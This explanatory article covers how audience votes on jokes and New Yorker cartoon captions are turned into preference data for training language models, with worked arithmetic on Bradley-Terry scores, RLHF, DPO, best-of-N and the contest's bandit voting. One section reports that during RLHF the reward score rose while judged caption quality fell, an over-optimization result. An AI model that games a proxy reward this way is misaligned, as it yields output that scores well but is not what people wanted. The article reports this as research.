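# Learning what audiences find funny: training AI models on large-scale votes about creative work

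## How a model can learn from votes, and why jokes are a hard case

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, then train it further so that its output suits its readers. For creative work, this further training can use audience votes, which are the ratings, upvotes and choices people make to show how funny or good they find a caption, joke or story. Magazines and websites have collected hundreds of millions of these votes, mostly to pick winners or sort a page. Researchers now use them to teach models to judge and write creative work.

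Votes are needed because no program can check whether a joke is funny in the way that it can check a sum or test whether a piece of code works. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Which poem is better can be judged only by people's preferences, because the question has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States.

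Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict upvotes on Reddit's joke forum in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They scored each method by how often it ranked a well-voted joke above a poorly voted one, so guessing would score 50%. Automatic checks on the text reached 63%. Adding written criteria for a language model to apply, such as whether the joke misdirects the listener before a reveal, raised this to 72%, and a model trained on the jokes and votes reached 76%. Written criteria can therefore describe much of what that crowd likes, but the researchers needed the votes to choose them, since they kept the criteria that best predicted the votes.

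### From votes to preference pairs

The example throughout is a cartoon of lost, worried-looking aliens in a shopping mall. It comes from contest 895 of the New Yorker's weekly caption contest, in which readers rate captions that other readers send in. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) prints several captions for the cartoon. Caption A, the magazine's final pick, reads "Oh sure, now you look at a map." Caption B, written by OpenAI's model GPT-4o, reads "We travel light-years, and we still need directions!" The votes described below for these captions are hypothetical.

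Most of the training methods need a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt and a label showing which one people preferred. Here the prompt is the cartoon or a written description of it.

With ratings on a scale, each reader scores one caption at a time, say 1 for unfunny, 2 for somewhat funny and 3 for funny. If caption A averages 1.8 and caption B averages 1.3, the pair is labeled "A over B". A small gap could be due to chance, so Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the two averages were at least three standard deviations apart, combining the deviations of both captions. "Standard deviation" here presumably means the uncertainty of each average, which shrinks as votes come in, because single votes on such a short scale vary too much for pairs to pass otherwise. The rule makes the labels more reliable, but it also means the model trains only on easy comparisons.

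An upvote shows that someone approved of a joke, but it doesn't rate the joke on a scale or compare it with another. To get a comparison, a researcher can pair two jokes and label the one with the higher vote total as preferred. But the total also depends on how many people saw each joke. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, treat labels from Reddit votes as noisy because visibility and timing can affect them as well as funniness. A joke posted at a busy hour may get more votes than a better one posted at night.

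A direct choice between A and B needs no conversion. It also keeps the setting the same for both captions, because the same reader sees them at the same moment. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the reader prefers the winner. Lambert describes five-step and eight-step scales for this, but the usual practice is to keep only the winner. When training its Llama 2 models, Meta tried using the strength of preference by requiring a wider score gap where people had a stronger preference. It dropped the idea in Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

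A pair therefore doesn't show whether the winner was any good, since two bad captions can still form a valid pair. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the amount of evidence. A contest with 6,000 captions allows about 18 million pairs, all about one drawing. Lambert notes that pairs sharing a prompt correlate strongly, and that a reward model trained on them carelessly will overfit, meaning it fits the training examples without learning much that carries over to new prompts. OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, by averaging all the pairs from a prompt into a single update.

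### From pairs to scores

The Bradley-Terry model is a formula that gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that people prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of the two captions and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, a reader has a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. We can also use the formula to estimate the gap from votes. If 73 of 100 readers choose A, the best estimate is about 1.

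The probabilities depend only on the gap between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change them, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. In caption contests, if voters only compare captions for the same drawing, we also can't tell from their votes whether the best caption for one drawing is funnier than the best caption for another.

### Training on the votes

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is further training of a model to imitate given examples. The developer gives the model a description of the cartoon followed by caption A, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each word of the caption more likely. For example, the adjustment raises the probability of "map" after "Oh sure, now you look at a". SFT doesn't use caption B, so it can't teach the model that B is worse. The votes affect training only through the choice of captions to imitate.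 SFT comes first in the standard recipe because it teaches the model to write in the right form.

**A reward model** is trained on human preferences to score outputs, and the score serves as a proxy for human approval. Developers usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number. They run the model on the cartoon with caption A, then with caption B. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer A. If people did prefer A, training reduces a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability.

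Suppose the untrained reward model scores A one point below B. The predicted chance that A beats B is 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to raise A's score relative to B's. Once A leads by one point, the chance is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score a caption that nobody has voted on, which the Bradley-Terry formula alone cannot do. The natural test is ranking accuracy, which measures how often a judge picks the caption in a pair that the crowd rated higher. Guessing would give 50%.

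**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. After SFT, the writing model produces a new caption for the aliens, and the reward model scores it. A learning algorithm then makes the word choices in that caption more likely if the score is above the model's average and less likely if it is below. This repeats over many batches, and no person votes during the process.

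That means RLHF needs fewer votes, but it also creates a problem. The reward model learned from the kind of captions people voted on, and the writing model can drift into different text, where a high score is no longer a reliable sign that people would find it funny. Lambert calls this over-optimization. Developers limit it with a penalty that grows as the writing model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of its starting state. Zhang and colleagues suspect that jokes are especially exposed, because a very small change in wording can ruin one. For example, "Oh sure, now you are consulting a map" has the same content as caption A but is barely a joke.

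**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It, too, uses a frozen copy of the starting model. Let RA be the probability of caption A under the model in training, divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and let RB be the same ratio for caption B. DPO replaces the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with

β × (log RA − log RB)

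where β is a constant that the developer picks, and then reduces the same penalty as before. At the start both ratios are 1, the gap is 0 and the predicted chance is 50%. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β at 0.1 the gap is 0.14 and the chance is about 53%, so there is still plenty of penalty left to remove.

Lambert points out that DPO often makes both captions less probable, the rejected one more so. The penalty then shrinks even though the model has become less likely to write caption A, the preferred one. But DPO never scores newly written captions, so it avoids the unreliable scores that can distort RLHF training. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in several comparisons on general tasks, but that many developers use DPO because it is much simpler to run.

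**Best-of-N** means generating N outputs and keeping those that the reward model scores highest, without changing the generating model. A developer might request ten captions for the aliens cartoon and show readers only the top one. If the reward model ranked captions perfectly, the chosen caption would be among the best tenth of what the generating model can produce about 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt. The developer has to generate and score ten more captions for each new cartoon, and the method can't produce a caption that the model would never write.

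### A language model in place of the voter

An LLM judge is a language model used in place of a person to choose the better of two outputs. The developer gives it instructions, the description of the cartoon and the two captions, and it picks one. This requires no votes. Lambert reprints an influential early prompt that instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them. Those instructions do not always work. Lambert notes that GPT-4 has a known bias toward longer answers and toward text resembling its own, which would make it a poor judge between caption A and caption B, because the closely related GPT-4o wrote B.

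The same arithmetic can be applied to an LLM judge's verdicts as to human votes. *HumorRank* (2026) describes a leaderboard in which a judge picks the funnier of two jokes that different models wrote for the same input, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the picks into a ranking. The result looks like that of a public contest, although no audience took part. Checking whether an LLM judge agrees with a particular crowd requires votes from that crowd.

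### Surprise, noise and taste

Jokes are difficult partly because of how they work. According to the most common account, incongruity-resolution theory, a joke breaks an expectation and then makes sense of the break. Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, takes an example from the psychologist Jerry Suls. O'Riley is on trial for armed robbery, the jury finds him not guilty, and he asks whether that means he can keep the money. The question is puzzling coming from an innocent man, but it makes sense once the listener works out that he did it. Caption A works in a similar way. Beings who can cross space have got lost in a mall, and the line makes sense of this by turning them into a bickering couple in a car. Ritchie warns that nobody has stated the theory precisely and that it does not cover every joke. Still, it explains why the reaction depends on the listener,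 who has to hold the expectation and supply the missing piece. Arnett, Nguyen and Jiang (2026), in *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research*, give the example of engineers who call their short bursts of free project time "FedEx days", which isn't funny to anyone who does not connect the company with overnight delivery.

People disagree about jokes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures on how well raters agree, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.16 for crowd ratings of how funny about 27,000 tweets were, and 0.19 for three comedians' ratings of the originality of 240 jokes. It was 0.52 for ratings of how offensive jokes were, though these came from a different set of raters and texts.

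A low figure of this kind has two possible causes, noise and taste. The same person might vote differently tomorrow because of mood, fatigue or a slip of the finger, and people also have lasting differences in what they find funny. Spangher and colleagues combine both causes in a single leftover term in their equation, "noise & personal preference", and they are hard to separate with only one vote per person.

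Suppose that 60% of votes go to caption A and 40% to caption B. In one possible audience, every reader has a 60% chance of choosing A on any given day. In another, 60% of readers always choose A and 40% always choose B. Both audiences produce the same split, and therefore the same Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.4. Collecting more votes does not help to tell them apart, because the measured share approaches 60% in both. It typically misses the true share by about 5 percentage points with 100 voters and by about half a point with 10,000.

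Asking the same people twice distinguishes torn readers from those with settled tastes. Torn readers who choose one option 60% of the time would repeat their first answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4), while readers with settled tastes would always repeat it. A record of who cast which vote can also help if the same groups of people repeatedly vote together.

The difference matters once someone trains a model on the votes. If training pushes a writing model hard toward the higher score, it will produce captions like A nearly every time. The torn readers lose little, since any of them might have picked A anyway. In the divided audience, four readers in ten get the caption they like less every week, and the reward model's score doesn't reflect this. Tikhonov and Ivanov therefore treat funniness labels as samples from a distribution of preferences, with groups that disagree systematically,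 and argue that a joke has to suit a particular audience.

More votes average out noise only if voters' errors are independent. When people can see the running total, they may follow it, so a few unusually high or low early votes can skew later ones. Researchers call this herding. Even independent votes reflect differences in taste, so a developer who wants a single score from a divided audience has to choose how to combine the votes, even if that choice is a plain average.

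## How the New Yorker caption contest collected and ranked its votes

Since 2005, the New Yorker has printed a cartoon without a caption each week and invited readers to supply one. At first the editors read all the entries themselves. More than 5,000 readers sent in captions, the editors picked three, and readers voted for the funniest, according to Radev, Stent and colleagues in *Humor in Collective Discourse*. Bob Mankoff, then the cartoon editor, and his team sifted through more than 2 million entries, according to the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery. In November 2015 the magazine began asking readers to do the first sorting, using software proposed by Robert Nowak, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Researchers now use the ratings from that first sorting to train and test models.

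### One week's contest

The Christian Science Monitor reports that anyone aged 13 or over can enter one caption, on The New Yorker's website or on Instagram. About 6,000 captions arrive in an average week. The editorial staff remove offensive entries, and the rest go to a public web page that shows the cartoon, one caption and three buttons: "unfunny", "somewhat funny" and "funny", scored 1, 2 and 3. After each click, a new caption appears under the same cartoon. Voters can stop whenever they like, though the page includes the advice that "five is too few and five thousand is way too many". The page shows no running totals, so earlier votes are unlikely to influence later ones.

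The editors then choose three finalists. Rachel Aster Perlman, the deputy cartoon editor, said in a newsletter interview, reprinted in the blog post *New Yorker Yacks and Yucks*, that she and the cartoon editor, Emma Allen, consult the top hundred or so captions in the readers' ranking. They do not have to follow its order. Mankoff told Palm Beach ArtsPaper that in his time, too, the editors combined the ranking "with what we like".

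The editors also consider how many people sent in the same joke, which a voter looking at one caption at a time can't see. For a cartoon of a hammerhead shark playing poker, "card shark" was a very popular entry, and Perlman counted that against it. If fewer than five people send exactly the same joke and the editors love it, the first to submit it becomes the finalist. When people word the same joke differently, the editors choose the best wording. For a cartoon of a fish reading a book out of the water, they preferred "Obviously, the light is better up here" to another entrant's "The light's probably better."

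Finally, the magazine prints the three finalists, and readers choose the winner in a separate vote. In the week that Palm Beach ArtsPaper describes, readers made 560,000 judgments on about 7,800 captions in the first round, and about 26,000 people voted on the finalists.

Zhang and colleagues collected 284 million first-round ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests over eight years. The mean rating is 1.21, which is what a caption would get if, for example, 83% of voters clicked "unfunny", 13% "somewhat funny" and 4% "funny". The top ten captions in each contest average 1.82, still below the 2 that represents "somewhat funny". Perlman joked that voters mainly click "unfunny" because "people are cruel and self-serving", but voters may well include contestants, who have a reason to mark their rivals down.

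In the aliens contest, caption A ("Oh sure, now you look at a map") ranks second in the top ten that Zhang and colleagues show, behind "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?"

### Choosing which caption to show next

An average contest collects about 780,000 ratings. If the web page picked captions at random, each would get about 130 ratings, and voters would spend most of their time on captions with no chance of winning. Nowak wanted "to drive the crowd to the top funniest captions", he said in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *How New Yorker cartoons could teach computers to be funny*.

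Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler trying to find which of several slot machines pays best. Each caption is a machine, and each rating is a pull. If the software always showed the caption with the best average so far, a good caption might never recover from two bad early votes. To prevent this, the software adds a bonus to each caption's average, which is large when the caption has few ratings and shrinks as more come in. The average plus the bonus is called an upper confidence bound (UCB), and it is roughly the highest that the caption's true average could plausibly be.

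In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Show every caption at least once.
2. For each caption, compute the index: its average rating + √(2 ln(4N²) / N), where N is the number of ratings it has received and ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Show the caption with the highest index to the next voter.
4. Record the rating, update that caption's average and N, and go back to step 2.

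After 85 ratings, 4N² is 28,900 and its logarithm is 10.3. Doubling that, dividing by 85 and taking the square root gives a bonus of about 0.49. After 821 ratings the bonus is about 0.19. A caption that averages 1.2 after 85 ratings and one that averages 1.5 after 821 therefore both have an index of 1.69. The first has the same priority for the next vote despite its lower average because less is known about it. If it gets 15 more ratings and still averages 1.2, its index drops to 1.66, below the second caption's.

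The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For independent ratings between 1 and 3, the chance that a caption's average is too low by more than the bonus is at most 1/(4N²), so at 85 ratings it is at most 1 in 28,900. The bonus is so conservative because the inequality has to hold for any pattern of ratings, including the most variable one, in which half the voters click "unfunny" and half click "funny".

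### A tighter bound for unfunny captions

Caption ratings are far from that worst case. If a caption averages 1.05, almost everyone has clicked "unfunny", so its ratings can't vary much and the average is quite precise. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) presents a method that makes use of this low variation. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities fits another, and "LUCB" stands for lower and upper confidence bounds.

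The method first rescales the ratings to 0, ½ and 1. Let x be a caption's average so far and m a candidate for its true average. The mismatch between them is

D(x, m) = x ln(x/m) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − m))

The upper bound is the largest m for which the mismatch D stays below a threshold that shrinks as ratings come in. When x is near the bottom of the scale, D grows quickly as m rises above x, so the method rules out high values of m after fewer ratings.

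Take a caption that averages 1.05 after 85 ratings, which is 0.025 on the new scale. With a threshold of ln(4N²)/N, which gives the same level of confidence as before, the largest acceptable m is about 0.18, or 1.36 on the original scale. The bonus has gone from 0.49 to 0.31. The older formula would need about 255 ratings to bring it that low. For a caption that averages 1.21 the saving is smaller, from 0.49 to 0.41. (The threshold in the 2017 method has a different form and grows more slowly inside the logarithm, but the advantage comes from the same place.)

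The new method also changes which captions voters see. At each step it shows the leader, which is the caption with the best average, and the challenger, which is the caption with the highest upper bound among the rest. It then updates both averages and repeats. It can stop once the leader's lower bound is above the challenger's upper bound, because the leader is then almost certainly the best.

Mankoff and colleagues tested their bound against two older ones in simulations with 1,000 items. With the new bound, finding the best item took about 20% fewer ratings in one simulation and 30% fewer in another. They then resampled real votes from two contests. In contest 512, where the top caption scored 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, the new bound did much better. In contest 558, where the top caption scored only 0.536, the three bounds performed about the same. This was expected because the older bounds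 are already fairly good for averages near the middle of the scale.

The voting ran on NEXT, a platform that researchers at Wisconsin built and described in *NEXT*. They designed it so that experimenters could plug in any adaptive algorithm, meaning one that uses past answers to choose the next question. According to NEXT's *Crowdsourcing interface*, earlier contests used lil'UCB, a refinement of the index above, and later ones used KL-LUCB. Contests 497 to 519 also collected some ratings without adapting to past answers, contest 540 collected only such ratings, and contest 559 compared the two adaptive algorithms with random sampling.

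A few contests used other questions. In contests 508 and 509, the page devoted the second half of the week to the top 25 captions and also asked voters which of two captions was funnier. In contest 560, some voters rated how original a caption was. The file with those ratings still has columns named "funny", "somewhat_funny" and "unfunny", so anyone who trains a model on it without reading the documentation will mistake ratings of originality for ratings of humor.

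### How much the ranks can be trusted

Adaptive voting distributes ratings very unevenly. The top 5% of captions get about 821 ratings each and the bottom half about 85. In a contest with 6,000 captions, the best 300 receive roughly 246,000 ratings in total, about as many as the worst 3,000. The 2,700 captions in between get around 100 each, so the software measures them hardly any better than the bottom half.

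The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. It equals the standard deviation of single ratings divided by √N, where N is the number of ratings. The 83%, 13% and 4% split above gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the standard error after 85 ratings is about 0.054. A top caption that averages 1.82 might have 42% "unfunny", 34% "somewhat funny" and 24% "funny" votes. Its standard deviation would be about 0.8, and its standard error after 821 ratings would be about 0.028. About ten times as many ratings only halve the error here because votes on top captions vary more.

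Even small errors like these can move a caption many places, because thousands of captions have scores in a narrow range. Suppose that the bottom 3,000 captions of a contest average between 1.05 and 1.20, the next 2,700 between 1.20 and 1.50, and the top 300 between 1.50 and 1.90. If the captions are spread evenly within each range, an error of 0.05 moves a caption in the bottom half by about 1,000 places. In the middle range, where the standard error is about 0.06, the shift is more than 500 places. Among the top 300, an error of 0.028 moves a caption about 20 places, and fewer for the leaders, which can collect between 1,000 and 5,000 ratings each. So the ranking is good enough for editors who plan to read the top hundred, but the difference between ranks 2,000 and 2,400 means very little.

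*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tasks for language models, includes one in which the model must pick the funniest caption from a group made up of one from the top ten and the ten ranked 1,000 to 1,009. The order of the ten lower captions is mostly chance, but it doesn't affect the correct answer.

Adaptive voting also biases the averages slightly. If a caption's first ratings are unluckily low, the software shows it less, so it gets fewer later votes to correct its score. A caption with a lucky start gets more votes, which bring its average back toward the true value. Captions that drop out early tend to have averages that are a little too low. The large bonus limits this effect because it makes the software keep showing unlucky captions for dozens of ratings. Voters late in the week also see better captions on average than early voters did, which may make them stricter.

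NEXT labels the adaptive ratings "biased" and the random ones "unbiased" for this reason. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) describes a contest with random voting, number 641, in which each of 9,061 captions got about 155 ratings. (NEXT's documentation lists that contest as adaptive, but such even counts suggest random sampling.) With 155 ratings, the standard error for a typical caption is about 0.04, compared with 0.054 under adaptive voting. For a top caption it is about 0.064, more than twice the adaptive figure. Random voting would suit training a model on the whole range of captions, but the magazine needed to find the best ones.

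### Which pairs pass the three-deviation rule

If "standard deviation" in Zhang and colleagues' rule for preference pairs meant the spread of single ratings, then by these figures a typical top-ten caption could never form a pair. At the hypothetical averages used earlier, 1.8 for caption A and 1.3 for caption B, the standard deviations would be about 0.79 and 0.59. Combined (the square root of the sum of their squares), these come to 0.98. The rule requires a gap of three standard deviations, so the captions would have to be nearly 3 points apart on a scale only 2 points long. The gap would be too small even in the most favorable case, where every voter rates the rival caption "unfunny" and its ratings don't vary at all. If a top-ten caption with a typical average of 1.82 got only "unfunny" and "somewhat funny" votes, its standard deviation would be 0.38. It would then have to lead the rival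 by 1.15 points, but it leads by only 0.82.

The rule works if it uses standard errors. If A has 821 ratings and B has 85, their standard errors are about 0.027 and 0.064, so the required gap is about 0.21, and the actual gap of 0.5 easily exceeds it. NEXT's code gives some indirect support for this reading. Its summary files hold a "precision" value for each caption, which the script in NEXT's *Ratings for top captions* draws as an error bar around the average. The script limits the vertical axis to the scores of roughly the top hundred captions, and bars as long as the standard deviation of single ratings would probably run off the chart. This doesn't prove which quantity the pair selection used, but the arithmetic makes the standard deviation of single ratings very unlikely.

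The rule also determines which captions a model learns from. Two captions from the bottom half, with 85 ratings each, need a gap of roughly 0.2 to form a pair. In the example contest above, the whole bottom half spans only 0.15, so hardly any such pair would qualify. Most pairs therefore contain a fairly successful caption and a weaker one.

Some wrong pairs will still pass by chance because there are so many candidates. The bottom 3,000 captions form about 4.5 million pairs. If all of those captions were equally funny, about 0.27% of the pairs, or 12,000, would pass.

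### Whose votes these are

The voters were people who found the contest page and chose to rate captions. Mankoff's remark to Palm Beach ArtsPaper that "anyone who's entered can judge" suggests that many were contestants. Contestants could mark rivals down, but they would struggle to promote their own captions because the software selects which ones they see. Someone who rates 50 randomly chosen captions out of 6,000 has less than a 1% chance of seeing their own. Harsh voting also has little effect on the ranking if it affects all captions equally. The most active voters may distort the ranking more, because every rating has the same weight, so a person who rates 500 captions has a hundred times as much influence as one who rates five.

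The staff removed offensive captions before the vote, so a model trained on the votes has no examples of how this audience rates offensive jokes.

If editors mostly read the top hundred captions, one at rank 1,500 may have missed the final because no editor considered it. Spangher and colleagues, who decline to treat crowd humor ratings as ground truth, use the editors' finalists as their main label for this contest. For each contest, they compare the three finalists with, among others, the 20 captions the crowd liked best that the editors passed over. This is a hard test of editorial taste, but the set contains an unusually high share of crowd favorites, which they define as captions that scored above their contest's median. Half of all rated captions were crowd favorites, compared with 90% of the finalists and 20 near misses that had at least 100 votes. A model that separates finalists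 from near misses has therefore learned what editors prefer among captions that readers already liked.

Averages also hide differences in taste. A caption scores 1.8 if 80% of voters find it somewhat funny and the rest unfunny, but also if 40% find it funny and 60% unfunny. The summary files include the count for each button, so a researcher can tell these two captions apart. But the counts don't show whether the 40% who enjoyed one divisive caption are the same people who enjoyed another.

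Only the individual votes can show that, and NEXT has published many of them. By March 2019, its public collection held more than 89 million ratings of over 750,000 captions from 155 contests. Each record gives the caption, the answer, the time, how long the voter took to respond, which algorithm picked the caption, and a participant number. Researchers could use the response times to exclude people who clicked too fast to read, and the participant numbers to look for captions that the same voters liked. However, the fields NEXT describes don't include age or country, and the site assigns a new participant number at every visit. Researchers can therefore link the votes a person cast in one sitting, but they can't follow that person from week to week or tell whether the person would rate a caption the same way on another day.

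## Training caption writers on the New Yorker votes

Zhang and colleagues used the readers' ratings to train models to write captions for new cartoons. They started from two small open models, the text-only Mistral-7B and LLaVA, which also accepts images. They compared SFT on well-rated human captions, RLHF, DPO and best-of-N.

The test used 91 cartoons held out of training. For each cartoon, a model wrote ten captions, and a judge compared them with human captions from one of four levels of the readers' ranking: the top ten, ranks 200 to 209, ranks 1,000 to 1,009, and the median. The judges, all GPT-4 models, decided which group was funnier overall and, separately, which group had the best single caption.

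Median captions are weak opponents, since most voters click "unfunny" on them. Even so, no method won half of the overall comparisons against them:

| Method | Overall win rate against median human captions | Wins out of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.8% | 23.5 |
| SFT | 14.3% | 13 |
| RLHF | 24.7% | 22.5 |
| DPO | 31.3% | 28.5 |
| Best-of-N | 35.7% | 32.5 |

The percentages imply half wins, presumably because a tie counted as half a win or the judge saw each pair of groups in both orders.

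With only 91 cartoons, chance could account for some of these differences. DPO beat the untrained model by 5.5 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.7 points if we treat the two results as independent. Best-of-N's 9.9-point lead is about one and a half standard errors, and SFT's 11.5-point deficit is about two. The actual standard errors are probably a little smaller because every method was tested on the same cartoons. The table is stronger evidence that SFT hurt than that DPO or best-of-N helped.

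### The average caption and the best one

When the judge compared only the best caption from each group, DPO raised the win rate from 12.6% to 30.2%, a gain of about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Best-of-N had the highest overall win rate but did not improve the win rate for best captions. The best caption matters more in a contest because each entrant can submit only one.

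The reward model would produce this best-of-N result if it could reject weak captions but not recognize excellent ones. That is plausible because the three-deviation rule mostly kept pairs of a fairly successful caption and a weaker one, so the reward model was trained on many examples of what makes a caption fail and few of what separates a caption ranked 5th from one ranked 300th.

DPO's gain may have come from variety. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO made the model's captions more diverse, which was surprising because preference training usually narrows a model's output. Chatbots already repeat jokes often. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a count by Jentzsch and Kersting in which more than 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes were the same 25 jokes.

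Greater variety could explain the whole gain, even if the average caption got no funnier. Suppose each new joke has a 3.5% chance of beating the best human caption, a hypothetical figure chosen to fit the data. If a model's ten captions are variations on four jokes, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.965⁴, or 13%. With ten different jokes, it is 30%. These results are close to the two measured rates.

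The reason DPO would increase variety is less clear. One possible reason is that DPO often makes both captions in a pair less probable, as Lambert observed. The lost probability has to go to other captions, and if it spreads over many of them, the model repeats itself less. Tikhonov and Ivanov deliberately aimed for variety in their joke-writing system, which generates candidates that are as different as possible and then selects among them.

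### A rising reward and worse captions

Over 50 training steps of RLHF, the average score from the reward model rose from 0.006 to 0.259. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a caption from the end of training should then beat one from the start about 56% of the time. But the judge's win rate for the model against median human captions peaked at 24.7%, which is the RLHF figure in the table, and then fell to 5.0%. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed this decline and kept training.

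The fall from 24.7% to 5.0% is a drop of about 1.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale, while the reward model's score rose by 0.25. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because comparing groups of ten captions exaggerates the gap between single captions, but the measures moved in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues blame how sensitive jokes are to small changes in wording. The reward model's training data includes few good captions with their wording spoiled, so the model may score a spoiled version as highly as the original. Training the caption writer then reinforces the spoiled versions that score well, and the next batch of captions moves further from those people voted on.

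The success of best-of-N fits this account. Keeping one caption out of N can make any caption at most N times as likely as before. RLHF is limited only by the drift penalty, so it can turn a caption that was very unlikely into a common one.

Other explanations are also possible. The reward model might score captions too highly for a simple feature, such as a certain length or a stock opening, and RLHF would then train the writing model to produce that feature. Or the writing model might have started to produce nearly the same caption ten times, which would look bad beside a varied human group even if each caption were decent.

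Researchers could test the wording hypothesis with existing votes. Entrants often submit the same joke in different words, as they did for the fish reading above water, and voters rate each version separately. If the hypothesis is right, the reward model should be much worse at picking the better-rated wording of one joke than at picking the better-rated of two unrelated jokes. Two versions of a joke tend to get similar ratings, so the three-deviation rule probably removed most such pairs from training. The test would also need many pairs, because the rating differences are usually small and the error in a typical caption's average is about 0.05.

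People could also rate single captions saved at several points during the 50 steps. If the reward model's scores match their ratings at step 10 but not at step 40, drift probably caused the failure. Rating captions one at a time would also rule out repetition as the cause. The researchers could then add the new ratings to the reward model's training data and run RLHF again. If unfamiliar wording caused the failure, quality should last longer in the second run.

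A better judge would directly improve best-of-N. If funniness and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, a judge with 65% ranking accuracy that picks one caption out of ten will choose one about 0.7 standard deviations funnier, on average, than the model's typical caption. At 75% accuracy, the gain is about 1.1 standard deviations. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) focuses on building such a judge, as does a project at Koç University in Istanbul. The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) covers the Koç project and raises the question of whether AI that understands humor will also be able to write it.

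### GPT-4, crowd workers and a cartoon editor

All the win rates so far depend on GPT-4's judgments. If a judge made random errors in 30% of comparisons, a model that always wrote the worse caption would still win 30% of the time. Rates of 14.3% and 5.0% therefore mean that GPT-4 was responding to something fairly consistent in the captions. That could be funniness or a feature of style that human readers don't care about.

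Zhang and colleagues also had people compare captions by Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model from Anthropic, with the top ten human captions. Crowd workers preferred Claude's captions 35.4% of the time, and a former New Yorker cartoon editor preferred them 1.6%.

Careless voting by the crowd workers could account for part of that gap, because random answers pull any win rate toward 50%. But if the workers had shared the editor's taste, about 70% of their answers would have to be random to raise the rate from 1.6% to 35.4%, so a real difference in taste seems likely. The workers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and may not have been New Yorker readers. The top ten were the favorites of people who had chosen to spend time on the contest page.

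Captions A and B illustrate what the editor may have been responding to. Zhang and colleagues use them to argue that New Yorker humor has several layers, such as cultural references and wordplay. Caption B ("We travel light-years, and we still need directions!") states its contradiction outright, while caption A leaves the reader to recognize the bickering couple. Someone reading both quickly could reasonably like B just as much.

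The choice of human judge therefore changed the result far more than any training method did. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus was already competitive at writing captions that please the general public, but it was far from writing captions that the magazine would print.

These scores are out of date because Mistral-7B, LLaVA and Claude 3 Opus are far weaker than current models. A current model could score much higher without any training on the votes.

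### HOMER: planning the joke before writing it

Much of the later progress has come from giving stronger models better instructions. *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes HOMER, which divides caption writing among three roles, each played by a language model. It follows a theory that a joke combines two conflicting "scripts", or sets of expectations about a situation.

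One of their examples is a cartoon of an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups. HOMER works through it as follows:

1. The first role describes the scene and lists its conflicts, here between normal cups and oversized ones.
2. The second role picks possible targets for the joke, such as the cups, and builds a chain of associations from each. Coffee leads to milk, and milk leads to a cow.
3. It adds more words to each chain from a database of existing jokes and discards those that seem unlikely to help.
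4. The third role chooses a conflict, a target and one path through the associations, then writes the caption.

The result was "HR says we can expense a cow now." The human caption for the same cartoon was "Could you please pass me a cow?"

In step 3, HOMER scores each candidate word partly by its relation to the word already in the chain:

relevance = s + s × exp(−s) × o

Here, s measures how similar the two words are in meaning, and o measures how little their related concepts overlap. Both run from 0 to 1. If s is 0.5 and o is 0.9, the score is 0.77. If s drops to 0.1 and o stays at 0.9, the score is 0.18. A word therefore gets little credit for contrast unless it is related to the subject. HOMER adds credit for words that appear often in the retrieved jokes and for words that can serve as several parts of speech, which offer more chances for a pun.

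Shang and colleagues use the contest's ranking to choose which human captions to compare with HOMER's, but they do not train the caption writer on audience votes. GPT-5 judges the comparisons. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, HOMER's captions beat top-ten human captions 66.4% of the time. The win rate was 73.4% against captions ranked 200 to 209 and 76.3% against those ranked 1,000 to 1,009.

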